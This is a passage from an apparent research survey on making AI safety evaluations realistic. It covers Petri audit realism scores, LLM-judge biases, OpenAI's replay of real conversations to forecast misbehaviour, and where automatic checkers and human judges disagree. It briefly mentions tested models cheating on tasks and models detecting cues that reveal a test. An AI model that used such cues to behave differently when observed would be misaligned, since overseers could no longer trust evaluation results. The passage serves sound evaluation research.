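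Another measure, the *realism win rate*, is the share of comparisons in which a judge finds a test conversation more realistic than a real one. If the judge can't tell them apart, the rate should be 50%. In research from Anthropic's fellowship programme, the rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when Petri's auditor received real system prompts, tool definitions and code. How often the tested models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that repeated criticism and rewriting, combined with a real coding environment, tripled the realism win rate.

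The judge in these comparisons is usually a language model, and its verdict can depend on irrelevant details. *Measuring eval awareness* finds that judges rate a conversation as more realistic when it comes second in the pair. Win rates also suggested more realism than the scores the same judges gave to conversations one at a time, by 4 to 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 to 45 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Showing each pair in both orders would cancel the order effect on average, but it would not close the gap between win rates and individual scores.

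Testers may also have to switch on the realism filter themselves. It is off by default in *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' version of the tool, and uses a minimum score of 0.6 when enabled.

### Starting from real conversations

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses messages from real conversations instead of inventing users, so the messages are realistic. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has a new model answer instead. According to the full paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, the remaining work is mainly to replay enough conversations and recognise misbehaviour in the answers.

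The researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests. The last figure shows that the low rates weren't simply due to the model being bad at recognising tests.

Replaying is harder when the model uses tools, since files and web pages change and a repeated command could do damage. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, the simulated sessions won 11.6% of comparisons with real ones. The figure rose to 49.5% once the simulating model had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to other sources.

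OpenAI also checked whether the tests predicted what happened after release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in advance, and made similar predictions for earlier models in retrospect. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 answers, a typical prediction might be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were about ten times greater. Much of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real system, which suggests that a more realistic simulation would improve the predictions.

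Unlike a generative model, this method can't produce a type of request that no user has made yet. OpenAI also doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore still uses deliberately difficult tests for rare dangers.

Outside testers can't see private conversations. OpenAI tried the same method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that people had agreed to share. It warned that these conversations might be out of date and leave out sensitive uses. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so public conversations are a usable but less accurate substitute.

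### Where checkers and people disagree

| System under test | Who judges | What counts as valid | How often the automatic checker and people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Paid judges or volunteers, and detectors trained on the same data as the classifier | A person can give the image a label from the domain | 22% on average for Riccio and Tonella, 23% to 51% for Zhang and colleagues |
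| Driving system with altered scenery | Survey participants, and a program that compares road outlines | The road is the same as in the original picture | 22% (19 of 87 pairs) |
| Language model | Other language models, or the model under test | The conversation could pass for real use | *Petri 2.0* and OpenAI's report give no comparison with people |

The two 22% figures come from very different checkers. The VAE validators erred mostly by rejecting digits that people could read, and they caught almost none of the invalid images except among DeepJanus's drawings. The road check caught 20 of 23 invalid pairs. A tester who starts from a real or simulated input should therefore compare each altered version with the original on the features that determine the correct answer. An image generated from scratch has no original to compare it with, so a person is still the most reliable judge of its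 validity and label.

People may not be the right judges of whether tests for language models are realistic, because the results depend on what the model detects. A conversation could convince a person even though the model detects a repeated name or an oddly formatted tool response. Conversely, a conversation that seems unrealistic to a person may still produce normal behaviour in the model. Comparing the tests' predictions with the model's behaviour after release avoids both problems, but it works only for failures that occur often enough to count.
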